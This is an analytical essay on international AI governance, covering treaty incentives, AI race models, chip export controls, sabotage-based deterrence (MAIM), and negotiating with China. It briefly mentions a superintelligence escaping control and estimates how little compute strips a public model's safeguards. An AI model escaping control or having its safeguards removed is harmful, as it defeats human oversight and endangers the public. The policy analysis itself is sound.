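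Loss of control is only one of the disasters that *R* should include. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five, including misuse of obedient AI, preventive war and a gradual transfer of power to machines, and point out that solving alignment would remove only loss of control. Five independent risks of 0.6% each add up to almost 3%, which would be just enough for the great power to join.

The founders can also change the other terms. With no disaster risk, the great power would be indifferent between joining and staying out if they raised its penalty for staying out from 10 to 38, raised the benefits of joining from 6 to 34, or denied it enough chips to cut its chance of building frontier AI from 40% to 12%. Chip controls are therefore more than a penalty, because they reduce what the country can hope to gain by staying out.

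### Why demanding treaties lose members

No court or police force can make a sovereign state join a treaty or keep to it. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Scott Barrett (1994) modeled environmental treaties under this constraint in two ways, one of them a repeated game in which members could renegotiate. In both models, when many countries shared the resource, a treaty achieved little more than the countries would have achieved acting alone.

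Barrett (1999) argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that cooperation is often hardest when it would achieve the most. When the gains are large, stiff penalties are needed to stop countries from enjoying them without contributing. Those penalties usually hurt the countries that impose them too, so outsiders doubt the threat. Two patient countries can keep up full cooperation by threatening to retaliate, but with three or more, members may prefer to renegotiate rather than carry out a punishment that hurts them too. The threat of retaliation could therefore sustain an agreement between the United States and China, but it may not be enough when they try to extend the agreement to other countries.

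A treaty can also attract every country and still fail because its members weaken the limits until no country objects to them. The founders of an AI regime will be tempted to do this whenever a large country offers to join in exchange for a higher compute threshold.

In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) calculated how large a penalty would overcome free-riding on climate policy. He found that without a penalty, stable coalitions are tiny. In his simplest model, ten identical countries would form five separate pairs. He then simulated 15 regions deciding whether to join a club whose members set a minimum price on carbon dioxide and charge outsiders a uniform tariff on all their goods.

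| Minimum price per ton | Tariff needed |
|---|---|
| $12.50 or $25 | 3% captures all the possible gains |
| $50 | 5% captures nearly all of them |
| $100 | Even 10% does not bring in every region |

No region joined without a tariff. At a carbon price of $25 a ton, the United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining a club of rich countries that had no tariff, but gain $44.1 billion by joining one with a 4% tariff. At medium tariffs, the $100 target produced a lower average carbon price than the $50 target, because most regions preferred paying the tariff to joining. A halt at MIRI's thresholds might similarly restrain AI development less than a permit system that more countries accepted.

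Self-interest should produce more restraint on AI than on carbon emissions, because a country suffers on average less than a tenth of the climate damage it causes, whereas a government that lost control of a superintelligence would suffer along with everyone else. But a country that accepts limits on frontier AI may give up far more than one that accepts limits on emissions. The 4% tariff would cost the United States $15.6 billion a year if it stayed out, about 0.1% of its national income in 2011. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) cites estimates that AI could be worth $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year worldwide. Even 1% of the lower figure is about eleven times the cost of the tariff. Nordhaus also assumes that outsiders don't retaliate, which is a poor assumption about a great power.

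Tariffs could still work on countries with less to gain by staying out, but their effect would depend on who had already joined. A middling country with a 5% chance of building frontier AI, and otherwise the same numbers as the small state, would get 8 outside before penalties and 5 inside, so it would join only if the penalty exceeded 3. If the full penalty is 4 and each member imposes it in proportion to its share of the country's trade, the country joins only once members account for more than three quarters of that trade. Early recruits therefore matter most, and the founders may have to offer them better terms.

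However, better terms for some countries can cause problems. Nordhaus warns that a coalition becomes unstable when its members can bargain freely over the gains. Suppose three countries share gains of 300 equally. Two of them can vote to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, and a different pair can then overturn that bargain. A fixed formula, such as the equity that Forethought reserves for countries in good standing, avoids this problem as long as a majority can't easily amend it.

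### Formal models of AI races

Several recent models apply this kind of reasoning to AI. In a model by Abraham and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, two identical countries choose once, simultaneously, between a normal pace and a faster one with less attention to risk. The model assumes that exactly one of them will build AGI and that both hold the same view of the prize and the danger. If being first is worth more than the perceived risk of hurrying, both hurry. If the risk is greater, they may still hurry, but an agreement to keep to the normal pace becomes more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds risks that accumulate over time and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation against the spread of AGI.

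In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how bad a catastrophe has to be before a state prefers to pause. In their model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause for safety. A state that races is more likely to win against one that pauses, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that harms both. They measure that harm on a scale where winning safely is worth 1. The table gives the results of their formulas for a winner-takes-all race in which both sides are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible.

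| Stable outcome | Cost of catastrophe, equal rivals | Cost of catastrophe, leader with an 88% chance of winning an even contest |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Both race or both pause, depending on trust | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| The leader pauses and the other races | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

A lead has mixed effects in this model. With a lead, both sides are sure to pause at a cost of 3.6 rather than 8.9, because the follower has less chance of winning by racing. But a lead also creates a range in which a careful leader stops and a reckless follower uses the chance to catch up. Sharing the prize helps more reliably. If the loser of an even race kept 30% of the winner's payoff, mutual restraint would become possible at a cost of 0.8 and certain at 5.9.

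The hypothetical great power counts disaster as ten times as bad as having frontier AI is good, so in this model it would pause whatever an equal rival did. That result depends on the 15% risk, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys that asked researchers about several kinds of bad outcome. They also assume that a pause removes the danger entirely and that one side then builds superintelligence safely. A government that expected some danger to remain after a pause would have less reason to pause.

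Neither model includes the cost of checking on a rival. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) focuses on this cost. In its scenario, a leader and a follower six months behind agree to pause. If the follower cheats at the start, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's level, because it has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a follower that cheats after two years needs only 5.7 months. The leader then has less time to notice and restart its own programme, and inspectors have to find violations faster, which costs more.

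In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from a pause, 1 from a race and 3.2 from cheating without being caught in time. A country no longer gains by cheating once the chance of timely detection reaches about 32%, since 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is roughly 2.5. Neither country will pay more for inspection than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. With the assumed costs, the agreement can last 18.9 months. Halving the cost of inspection extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Both periods are much shorter than the five-year pause in Plan A.

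The payoffs are illustrative, so the 18.9-month figure is not a reliable basis for planning. The mechanism is more convincing. It implies that *K* in the joining inequality rises while a pause lasts, so a country could have good reason to join and good reason to leave two years later. A treaty that also limited the growth in computing power would slow this rise. The calculation also shows that deterrence alone provides little protection, since with a 32% chance of detection, a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

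Whether a country gains also depends on which agreement is chosen. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes comparing agreements by how much the first country to defect would improve its chance of winning the race. By that test, a treaty that left each country with a large stock of idle chips would be less stable than one that left each with few.

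The models by Abraham, Roussel and Gan all have two players, so they can help with the founding bargain but can't predict how a tenth or fiftieth country would respond to an existing regime. Barrett's and Nordhaus's work on agreements among many countries is still the better guide to extending a regime, although neither economist had AI in mind.

### Certifying countries

Jurisdictional certification is meant to build the incentives of a club into ordinary trade law. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, while each country's regulator would supervise its companies.

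The organisation would first agree on minimum standards with national regulators. In Trager and colleagues' sketch, countries would have to license frontier models trained with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP, companies that train with large amounts of compute, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Developers would describe a model's data, training and hardware before building it. Data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed companies. MIRI's proposal would ban training above the same 10²⁴ FLOP, while this one would allow it with a licence.

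Auditors would then examine whether each country had put the standards into law and could enforce them. They would follow the example of the Financial Action Task Force, an anti-money-laundering body that judges countries on results as well as legislation. Small countries without a regulator could ask the organisation to monitor their companies. Larger countries would keep foreign inspectors away from their laboratories' secrets. This should make the scheme easier for the United States and China to accept, but it would also make the auditors easier to deceive.

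Certification would matter because members would restrict trade with countries that lacked it. They would refuse to import AI products unless every country in the supply chain was certified, and they would refuse to export chips and models to uncertified countries. Similarly, the American aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines from the United States if that country falls short of international safety standards.

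Members might leave these trade bans to others, since each would lose business by imposing them. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest making enforcement a condition of certification. A country that went on trading freely with outsiders would lose its own certification, so governments could avoid enforcing the rules only by acting together. A few large markets could still bring down the whole system. If the United States left, its partners would have to choose between cutting off American AI and losing their certification, and many would probably keep American AI.

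The precedents are encouraging but limited. The Financial Action Task Force found that 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to measure whether money laundering fell as a result. They also cite a 2022 study finding that treaties enforced through trade or finance were the most likely to work.

Certification would not cover AI built under a government's direct authority for its military or intelligence services. A country could earn full certification and still develop its most dangerous model at an army laboratory. This gap may be tolerable for a small state, but a great power that wants frontier AI for strategic reasons would give up very little by joining. A regime meant to control such countries needs a separate agreement on military projects.

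### Goods made with AI

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, is the best-known success for trade restrictions of this kind. It banned trade in ozone-depleting chemicals between members and non-members, and rich members paid poorer ones to help them comply. Countries joined, so members hardly had to use the ban. When Russia later threatened not to comply, the other members hinted that they would restrict its trade, which was enough to make it comply.

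Barrett attributes the threat's credibility to what he calls trade leakage. Without a ban, factories in member countries would have lost business to competitors outside, so members had a selfish reason to impose one. Similarly, an AI developer that pays for inspections and safety tests will want its government to keep out cheaper services from countries that require neither. A ban on exporting chips is harder to sustain because the companies that comply with it lose sales.

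Members of the Montreal Protocol also threatened to ban goods made with ozone-depleting chemicals but not containing them, such as electronic parts cleaned with them. They never imposed this ban and never needed to. An equivalent ban on goods made with AI would cover a large part of the economy.

| What crosses the border | Ozone equivalent | Can members recognise it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | The chemicals | Usually, because few factories make them |
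| AI services from a foreign company | Products containing the chemicals | Yes, if the company sells them openly |
| Downloaded model weights | None | With difficulty, since anyone can copy, alter and rename them |
| Goods designed or produced with AI | Goods made with the chemicals | Not by examining them |

A customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car's brakes. The importer would have to supply records from every firm that worked on the car, much as the Forest Stewardship Council tracks certified wood from forest to shop. Wood is easier to track because it physically passes from one owner to the next, whereas an employee can consult a foreign model for ten minutes and leave no trace in the product. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and expect export rules to need further development.

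Barrett had the same doubt about climate tariffs, because it is practically impossible to calculate the emissions behind every traded product. Nordhaus avoids the problem by taxing everything an outsider sells at the same rate. He argues that all of a country's emissions harm others, not just those from producing its exports. This argument suits AI even better, since a dangerous model may never contribute to anything its country exports. The founders could impose a uniform tariff on uncertified countries, ban their AI services and stop exporting chips to them, without trying to identify goods made with AI.

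Trade law would be harder to satisfy. Trade agreements let governments restrict imports to protect life and health if they don't discriminate arbitrarily, and Trager and colleagues think restrictions on AI products could qualify. A tariff on shoes and coffee to punish a country's AI policy almost certainly wouldn't qualify. Nordhaus wanted governments to amend trade law for his climate club and forbid retaliation against it. The founders of an AI group would need a similar amendment or have to accept breaking the rules. Barrett (2008) warns in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that strong trade restrictions may lack legitimacy as well as credibility.

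### When only some countries join

A regime will operate for years before most countries belong to it, if they ever do. During that time only the members slow AI development, so the most careful governments lose ground to the least careful. MIRI concedes that one reckless project outside its proposed agreement could cancel out every member's caution.

In Gan's simulations, the risk of catastrophe depends heavily on what the outsider does next. Gan assumes an 80% chance of catastrophe if both countries develop AI at full speed, which is far higher than many experts would accept. A mutual pause of two years reduces this to 7% if the first country to finish can then make the other's project safe. If the follower instead completes its project by itself, the chance remains 79%. Some domestic safety rules lower the risk from the leader's own project but raise the global risk, because they slow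 the leader late in development, when AI is very capable and the follower can catch up. A country that restrains itself alone should therefore delay at the stage when its rival can least exploit it.

AI development can also move to countries outside the agreement. Researchers may emigrate, companies may build data centres abroad, and a member government may secretly place forbidden work in a country that inspectors can't enter. Scher and colleagues name outsiders and secret projects by members as two ways their agreement might fail, and each makes the other more likely. Companies outside would then undercut those inside, which would lobby their governments to leave. Monitoring the outsiders also costs money, and each member pays more when there are fewer members to share the cost.

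Laboratories moving abroad can change the calculation for countries that originally had no reason to stay out. The small state in the first table joins as long as its chance of building frontier AI is below 6%. On its own it has a 1% chance, but foreign laboratories that relocated there might raise that above 6%, and would also pay rent and taxes. As more countries join, the remaining holdouts become more valuable to anyone who wants to avoid the rules. The penalties for staying out also grow, because more of a holdout's customers are members, and either effect could be stronger.

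MIRI relies mainly on chip export controls to limit what countries outside the agreement can do, and members would also stop those countries from renting their data centres. These measures would be strong for the first few years, but better algorithms would weaken them. If a holdout lost a fifth of its chips to wear every year while algorithms improved threefold, its effective computing power would still grow 2.4-fold a year. MIRI hopes that its ban on research would slow this improvement, and thinks that a country short of chips would need many years to overcome its disadvantage.

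To keep researchers from moving to holdout countries, MIRI's proposal would apply its research ban to members' citizens and companies wherever they worked. It would also pay former AI developers to do safer work, making them more expensive for a holdout to hire. Few people have the necessary skills, so paying them well would cost very little compared with the data centres they would otherwise use. A ban on working abroad would be much harder to enforce, and it would treat scientists as criminals even if they had broken no law in their new country.

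A state with few chips, few researchers and no wish to host foreign laboratories adds little danger by staying out, and Forethought's category of good standing would suit it. The founders should concentrate on countries that have a real chance of building frontier AI or could offer its developers a refuge. They also need to keep the members they have. MIRI's draft would require a country that withdraws to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters, but a government that leaves to race for advanced AI would have a strong reason to keep its chips.

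## Acting against countries that develop outside the regime

Most countries that stay out add so little danger that the founders can wait for them to change their minds. The founders need enforcement against a country that refuses every offer and builds dangerous AI anyway, or that leaves the regime to do so. The mildest measures only slow such a project, while the harshest might stop it but might also start a war.

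### From refusing chips to bombing data centres

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI is unusually explicit about enforcement, including force.

| Measure | What it needs to work | Who decides under MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Denying chips and chipmaking equipment | Every major supplier takes part, and members can stop resale | Nobody has to; it covers all non-members from the start |
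| Sanctions, frozen assets, visa bans | The target depends on members' markets and banks | The Executive Council can call for them, and any member can impose them |
| Public attribution | Evidence that a government can publish without losing its source | Any member; a public statement must accompany any use of force |
| Cyber disruption | Access to the target's systems, prepared in advance | Any member with "credible evidence" |
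| Seizing or attacking chips | Their location, and a target that can't retaliate ruinously | Any member with "credible evidence" |

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to non-members. They would also need permission to sell non-members any chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better. Factories have made such chips since about 2011, and they are used in phones and cars. These restrictions would give governments a strong reason to join, but they could also hurt poor countries that have no AI projects.

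Sanctions work best on a country that needs the members' markets and would gain something by giving in. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 after years of sanctions backed by the UN Security Council, and most of those sanctions then ended. North Korea, which trades mainly with China, has been under UN sanctions since 2006 and has kept building nuclear bombs. Sanctions also tend to take years to work, which is too slow if an AI project needs only months.

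Other governments usually want evidence before they join sanctions. In October 1962, American aerial photographs helped persuade allies that the Soviet Union was putting missiles in Cuba. A photograph of a data centre, however, shows only a large building with cooling equipment. A government might need intercepted messages or a defector to prove that a forbidden training run was under way inside, and it could lose the source by publishing that evidence.

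The last two measures attack the project itself. Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly built, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, though MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) puts the share at only about 11% of those it could have hit. Sabotaged AI training may be easier to repair, because developers save copies of a model during training and can return to the last good one. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent.

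Under the draft, a member may use cyberattacks or force on its own judgement if it has credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence or is about to. Except in emergencies, it must first try milder measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. The draft presumes that any unauthorised work above its limits aims at superintelligence, which makes the accuser's case easier. The attacker must announce its purpose, its targets and its conditions for stopping, and may not annex territory or use the attack to change the government. Other members promise not to retaliate.

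The Executive Council reviews the attack afterwards, but the United States or China could veto a finding against itself. The founders could fix this by barring the attacker from voting on its own case. They should also define "credible evidence", since the draft lets whichever government wants to act decide what counts.

### What denying chips has achieved since 2022

American export controls are the best evidence on denial, although the United States has changed them often.

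| Date | Change in American policy towards China |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Bars the best AI chips and much of the equipment for making them |
| October 2023 | Bars the chips that Nvidia had redesigned to fit under the first limits |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China |
| July–August 2025 | Lets H20 sales resume, in return for 15% of the revenue |
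| December 2025–January 2026 | Opens the way to sales of the much stronger H200, in return for 25% |
| November 2026 | Requires a licence to rent Chinese companies large amounts of computing power abroad |

The controls have limited China's supply of computing power. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship its most advanced lithography machines to China, so SMIC has had to make its best chips with older ones, and Huawei's output remains a few per cent of Nvidia's. The controls have affected Chinese models less, since these trail American ones by only months. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on chips that Nvidia had designed to satisfy the 2022 rules, and bought them before the US government restricted those chips too.

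AI chips have been smuggled on a large scale. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips that together draw more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting its AI chips. But *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) reports that he told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it."

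At about one kilowatt for each H100 and its cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would power 1.5 million H100s, more than the one million at the top of MIRI's estimate for smuggling. These chips have many owners and are probably scattered over many sites. But if a tenth of them worked together, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, they could pass 10²⁷ FLOP in about 11 weeks. Leakage on this scale could break even the permissive limit in Forethought's Intelsat for AGI.

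For four years, Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. The November rule gives suppliers until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which also reports that $12.58 billion of cloud business has already stalled or collapsed. Chinese laboratories may respond by training at home and running their models in foreign data centres.

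Denial also gives Chinese chipmakers customers. Writing for investors, Castellano (2026) argues in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors* that the restrictions may help Huawei and Cambricon more than subsidies could. A guaranteed market doesn't provide the lithography machines China lacks, but it funds years of attempts to develop substitutes, so denial probably works better over three years than over fifteen.

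The reversals have weakened the controls too. A company that expects the next president or summit to lift a ban has less reason to give up the business. The November rule came out the week President Trump was due to visit China, amid divisions in his administration, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). A regime that counted chips at the factory could reduce smuggling, but companies that wanted to sell would put the same pressure on its members.

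### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Withholding chips can't stop a country that already has the ones it needs. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rival states to turn to sabotage. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. They call this system of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that seeks sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to disable the project.

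The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Under MAIM, a rival attacks an AI project before it succeeds rather than retaliating afterwards. The rival could escalate from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or power plants, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make this safer by discussing their limits in advance, building data centres away from cities and letting each other inspect them.

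MAIM would apply to a founding group as much as to a holdout. If nine democracies built superintelligence together, China and Russia would have the same reason for sabotaging their project as the democracies would have for sabotaging a Chinese one. MIRI's proposed halt avoids this problem because its founders would not be building superintelligence.

For the threat to work, rivals must be able to see the project, recognise when it is close to the danger line, and damage it badly enough to matter without setting off a larger war.

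AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments watch chips and data centres but could miss a new algorithm, as when DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025. They could also mistake a national cloud-computing programme for a bid for dominance. Most alarms may be false because real bids are rare. Suppose one large AI project in 50 is a real bid, and an intelligence agency recognises 90% of real bids but wrongly suspects 5% of ordinary projects. For every 50 projects, it would raise an average of 0.9 correct alarms and 2.45 false ones, so nearly three in four alarms would be false.

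Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous and that MAIM at least offers inspection as a remedy. They expect states to accept inspectors because the alternative is sabotage. MIRI calls this circular, since a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it needs the inspectors to detect. The state could threaten other assets instead, but there is little precedent for that kind of blackmail.

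Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line for acting against a country at "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that AI systems conduct fully autonomously. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, object that a country can approach such a line in steps too small to justify an attack. This is already a practical problem at Anthropic, where AI speeds up research that people still direct, and the change from help to autonomy can't be dated to a particular month.

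Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has brought down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to react. If it took days or weeks, as some critics think possible, the response would come too late. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at chip factories and large clusters, which rivals can see. That is more practical, but it would also forbid much harmless AI.

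Frontier projects are vulnerable to sabotage today because they need large, hot buildings and a fragile supply chain, and most laboratories have weak security. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that security would have to stay within a narrow range, strong enough to keep models from terrorists but weak enough to let rival states spy on and sabotage the projects. A company that protected its weights properly could move security outside that range.

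The threat of sabotage may also be too weak to deter. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, observe that a state that halts its project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed by a rival. The state therefore has little to lose by trying. Suppose success is worth *V*, failure costs the investment *I*, and sabotage succeeds with probability *q*. Attempting the project is better than giving up if (1 − *q*)*V* is greater than *qI*, so the threat deters only if *q* exceeds *V*/(*V* + *I*). If success is worth ten times the investment, sabotage has to work more than about 91% of the time.

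MIRI doubts that the threat of sabotage would stop a project, and says that in war games the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other while both kept developing AI. If an attack every six months sets a project back two months, the project still moves at two-thirds of its normal speed. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that sabotage may not stop a determined state, but reply that it would still slow the project and force the developer to spend money on protection, and that a state which kept going would reveal its intentions. These benefits are real, but they amount to delay. A regime could use that time to negotiate or finish safety work, but it should not expect the threat alone to end the project.

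**Avoiding a wider war.** Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same kind of ambiguity as evidence that deterrence works. Such ambiguity does deter attacks, but here it would protect the AI project, because China would have to fear nuclear retaliation for sabotaging an American data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja think governments will come to see a bid for superintelligence as aggression and sabotage as self-defence. No government has publicly adopted that view yet, and the first attack might come before the United States and China shared it.

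Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that MAIM is likely to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will eventually let a state build dangerous AI at smaller, better hidden sites. Researchers at RAND have proposed ways to rely less on MAIM. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would have the United States build defences that could withstand a rival's AI, without trying to win the race or slow it. Good defences would make a rival's lead less frightening and so reduce the temptation to attack the rival, but they would help little if the rival lost control of a superintelligence.

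### Giving many countries an off-switch

Multi-sovereign deterrence, a 2026 proposal, would give many states, rather than two rivals, the power to stop a project. An international organisation would gather most frontier computing power into a few monitored sites, far from cities. The organisation could cut off a member that broke the rules, and a minority of members, perhaps 30%, could switch the chips off without the organisation's consent. As a last resort, a state could attack a site alone, even if someone had taken control of the organisation.

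The 30% rule improves on a switch that any one government can use. If each of nine governments has a 2% yearly risk of being hacked or acting rashly, requiring three to act together cuts the chance of a hacked or rash shutdown from about 17% a year to about 0.06%. This assumes the risks are independent, which they might not be, since one hacker could attack several governments with the same method.

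France, Britain and the European Union would start the coalition and leave it open to everyone, including the United States and China. They would announce in advance, in deliberately vague terms, what kinds of AI development they might act to stop. France and Britain would also make their nuclear forces harder to disable, so that no AI power could ignore them. The warnings are meant to alarm the public and officials in the leading countries early enough for them to choose cooperation.

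The coalition would have difficulty establishing the regime. Off-switches work only on chips whose owners have accepted them, and most of the relevant chips are in the United States. Until the United States joined, the coalition would have to rely on trade pressure, cyberattacks and, ultimately, threatening to strike an ally that helps defend it. American leaders might not believe the threat. If they did, they might respond by hardening their data centres or ending the alliance, either of which would leave Europe with less influence over American AI.

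### Matching the measure to the target

A weak state that wants frontier AI has to import nearly everything it needs, so blocking those imports and imposing sanctions can largely stop it. In October 2003 Western governments diverted a Libya-bound ship carrying centrifuge parts. Libya was already discussing an end to its isolation, and that December it agreed to give up its nuclear programme in return for better relations. But Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, was overthrown and killed in 2011 during a rebellion that NATO supported with air strikes. The founders would have to convince a government in a similar position that disarming wouldn't leave it vulnerable.

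If a weak state hosts foreign chips, the suppliers may be able to disable them remotely, which is much safer than bombing them. Force would be feasible if that failed. In 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria and kept quiet about it. Syria did not retaliate, and Israel's silence made it easier for the Syrian government to do nothing. MIRI's draft would require a public statement, which would make abuse more difficult but also make it harder for the target to back down.

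Attacking a nuclear-armed state's territory risks a disaster as immediate as the one the attack is meant to prevent. In 1963 and 1964, before China had a bomb, American officials studied an attack on its nuclear sites and decided against it. Members could still deny a nuclear-armed state chips, expose its project, protect their own systems and perhaps use limited cyber sabotage. These measures would give members time to make the country an offer, which would have to be the main means of persuasion. If a regime can work only by using force against a nuclear power, that power should probably have been one of its founders.

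A private group has no embassy, export trade or territory to threaten. If its host government cooperates, the police can arrest its members and seize their computers. If it doesn't, the regime has to put pressure on the host, which may not know that the group exists. Deterrence is weakest against people who want to cause harm and don't expect to be found.

### What remains once capable weights are public

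Most of the enforcement ladder depends on a country needing a large training run, but released weights remove that need. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can stop people from using models that are already public. Their limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training would also be hard to enforce, because sixteen unmonitored H100s could reach it in about 72 days.

The same sixteen chips could run a very large model. Together they have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and a model with a trillion parameters needs about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each. Removing the model's safeguards would take very little computing. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, or piece of text. If the model uses 32 billion parameters at a time, retraining it on 10 million tokens would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations. That is a five-thousandth of the amount that would require approval under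 MIRI's proposal, and sixteen chips could do it in minutes.

Three kinds of enforcement can still reduce the damage a public model does, though none restores control over it. Members can limit how many copies anyone runs, since running thousands of agents takes far more than sixteen chips. Websites can stop hosting the weights, which won't recall existing copies but makes the model harder to find. Governments can guard the materials an attacker would need, for example by requiring companies that make DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences.

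The regime therefore has to act before a model's weights are released. MIRI's proposed ban on large training runs would prevent new open models at the frontier, but not the spread of existing ones. Forethought's plan has a larger gap, because anyone could train a model below 10²⁷ FLOP and publish it, and better algorithms would make such models more capable each year. A permit system needs a separate rule requiring developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before publishing its weights. The rule must also cover laboratories in countries outside the regime, since a single release would give everyone the model.

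### What the law allows against a state that signed nothing

A treaty binds only the states that accept it, so a non-member does not break the regime's rules by training a large model. Members can still take steps that are unfriendly but generally lawful, such as refusing to sell it chips, withholding aid or barring its officials, unless they have promised otherwise in another agreement. A state may take countermeasures, which would normally be illegal, only in response to a breach of international law, and they can't include force. Members might argue that reckless AI development breaches a state's duty not to let its territory be used to harm others, but no court has applied that duty to AI.

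Even seizing chips on their way to a holdout may be illegal. In December 2002 Spanish marines boarded a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen, but the United States let the cargo go because no law forbade Yemen from buying it. The centrifuge parts bound for Libya were easier to stop because the ship's German owner agreed to divert it. A regime could get similar results by asking permission in advance from shipping companies and the countries that register their ships.

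Many lawyers would treat a cyberattack that wrecked a data centre as a use of force, but governments disagree about whether an intrusion that only slows a computer or corrupts a file counts as one.

The UN Charter forbids force against another state except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. MIRI's draft claims self-defence under Article 51 and says that the speed of the threat may justify acting first. That claim is weak on the usual reading of Article 51, which refers to an armed attack that "occurs". Some governments also accept self-defence against an imminent attack, traditionally one that leaves no time for deliberation. A training run that might produce a superintelligence in a year, which might then escape control, falls far short of that standard. Members can agree not to call such a strike aggression, but the target would keep its rights under international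 law.

Scher and colleagues list precedents for states using force against weapons programmes, but these do not establish that the law permits it. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. Iraq then expanded its weapons work in secret. After the strikes of June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors lost track of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. An AI regime that attacked without approval could likewise lose track of what remained, and countries that had registered their chips would wonder whether the regime might use the register to choose targets.

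The Security Council could make enforcement lawful and bind countries that had not signed on to the regime. In 2004 its Resolution 1540 required every country to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from private groups. A similar resolution could require every country to report large chip clusters and stop training runs above a limit. Any of the five permanent members could veto it, so its chances would depend partly on which countries founded the regime. If the United States and China were the founders, they would still need Britain, France and Russia to support the resolution or abstain. A coalition of democracies could face a veto from China or Russia, most likely when it wanted to act against one of them.

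## Negotiating with China

China's absence would weaken a control regime more than any other country's. Its laboratories are only months behind the American ones, and because it has nuclear weapons, other governments can't safely force it to stop developing advanced AI. The regime's founders therefore need to offer terms that China would rather accept than refuse. The American and Chinese governments discussed AI in Geneva in 2024 and opened a new dialogue on it in September 2026, but they have not yet agreed to any limits on what either country may build.

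### What the two governments have agreed

Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, held the first session of their countries' AI dialogue in New York during a round of trade negotiations, according to *中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, a report by the Chinese state broadcaster's 央视新闻. President Xi Jinping visited Washington a few days later. He and President Trump agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

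The two governments use different names for the subject of their talks. The White House announced that both sides would call AI "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, kept the term "AI" in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Both governments expected the next round of talks by November.

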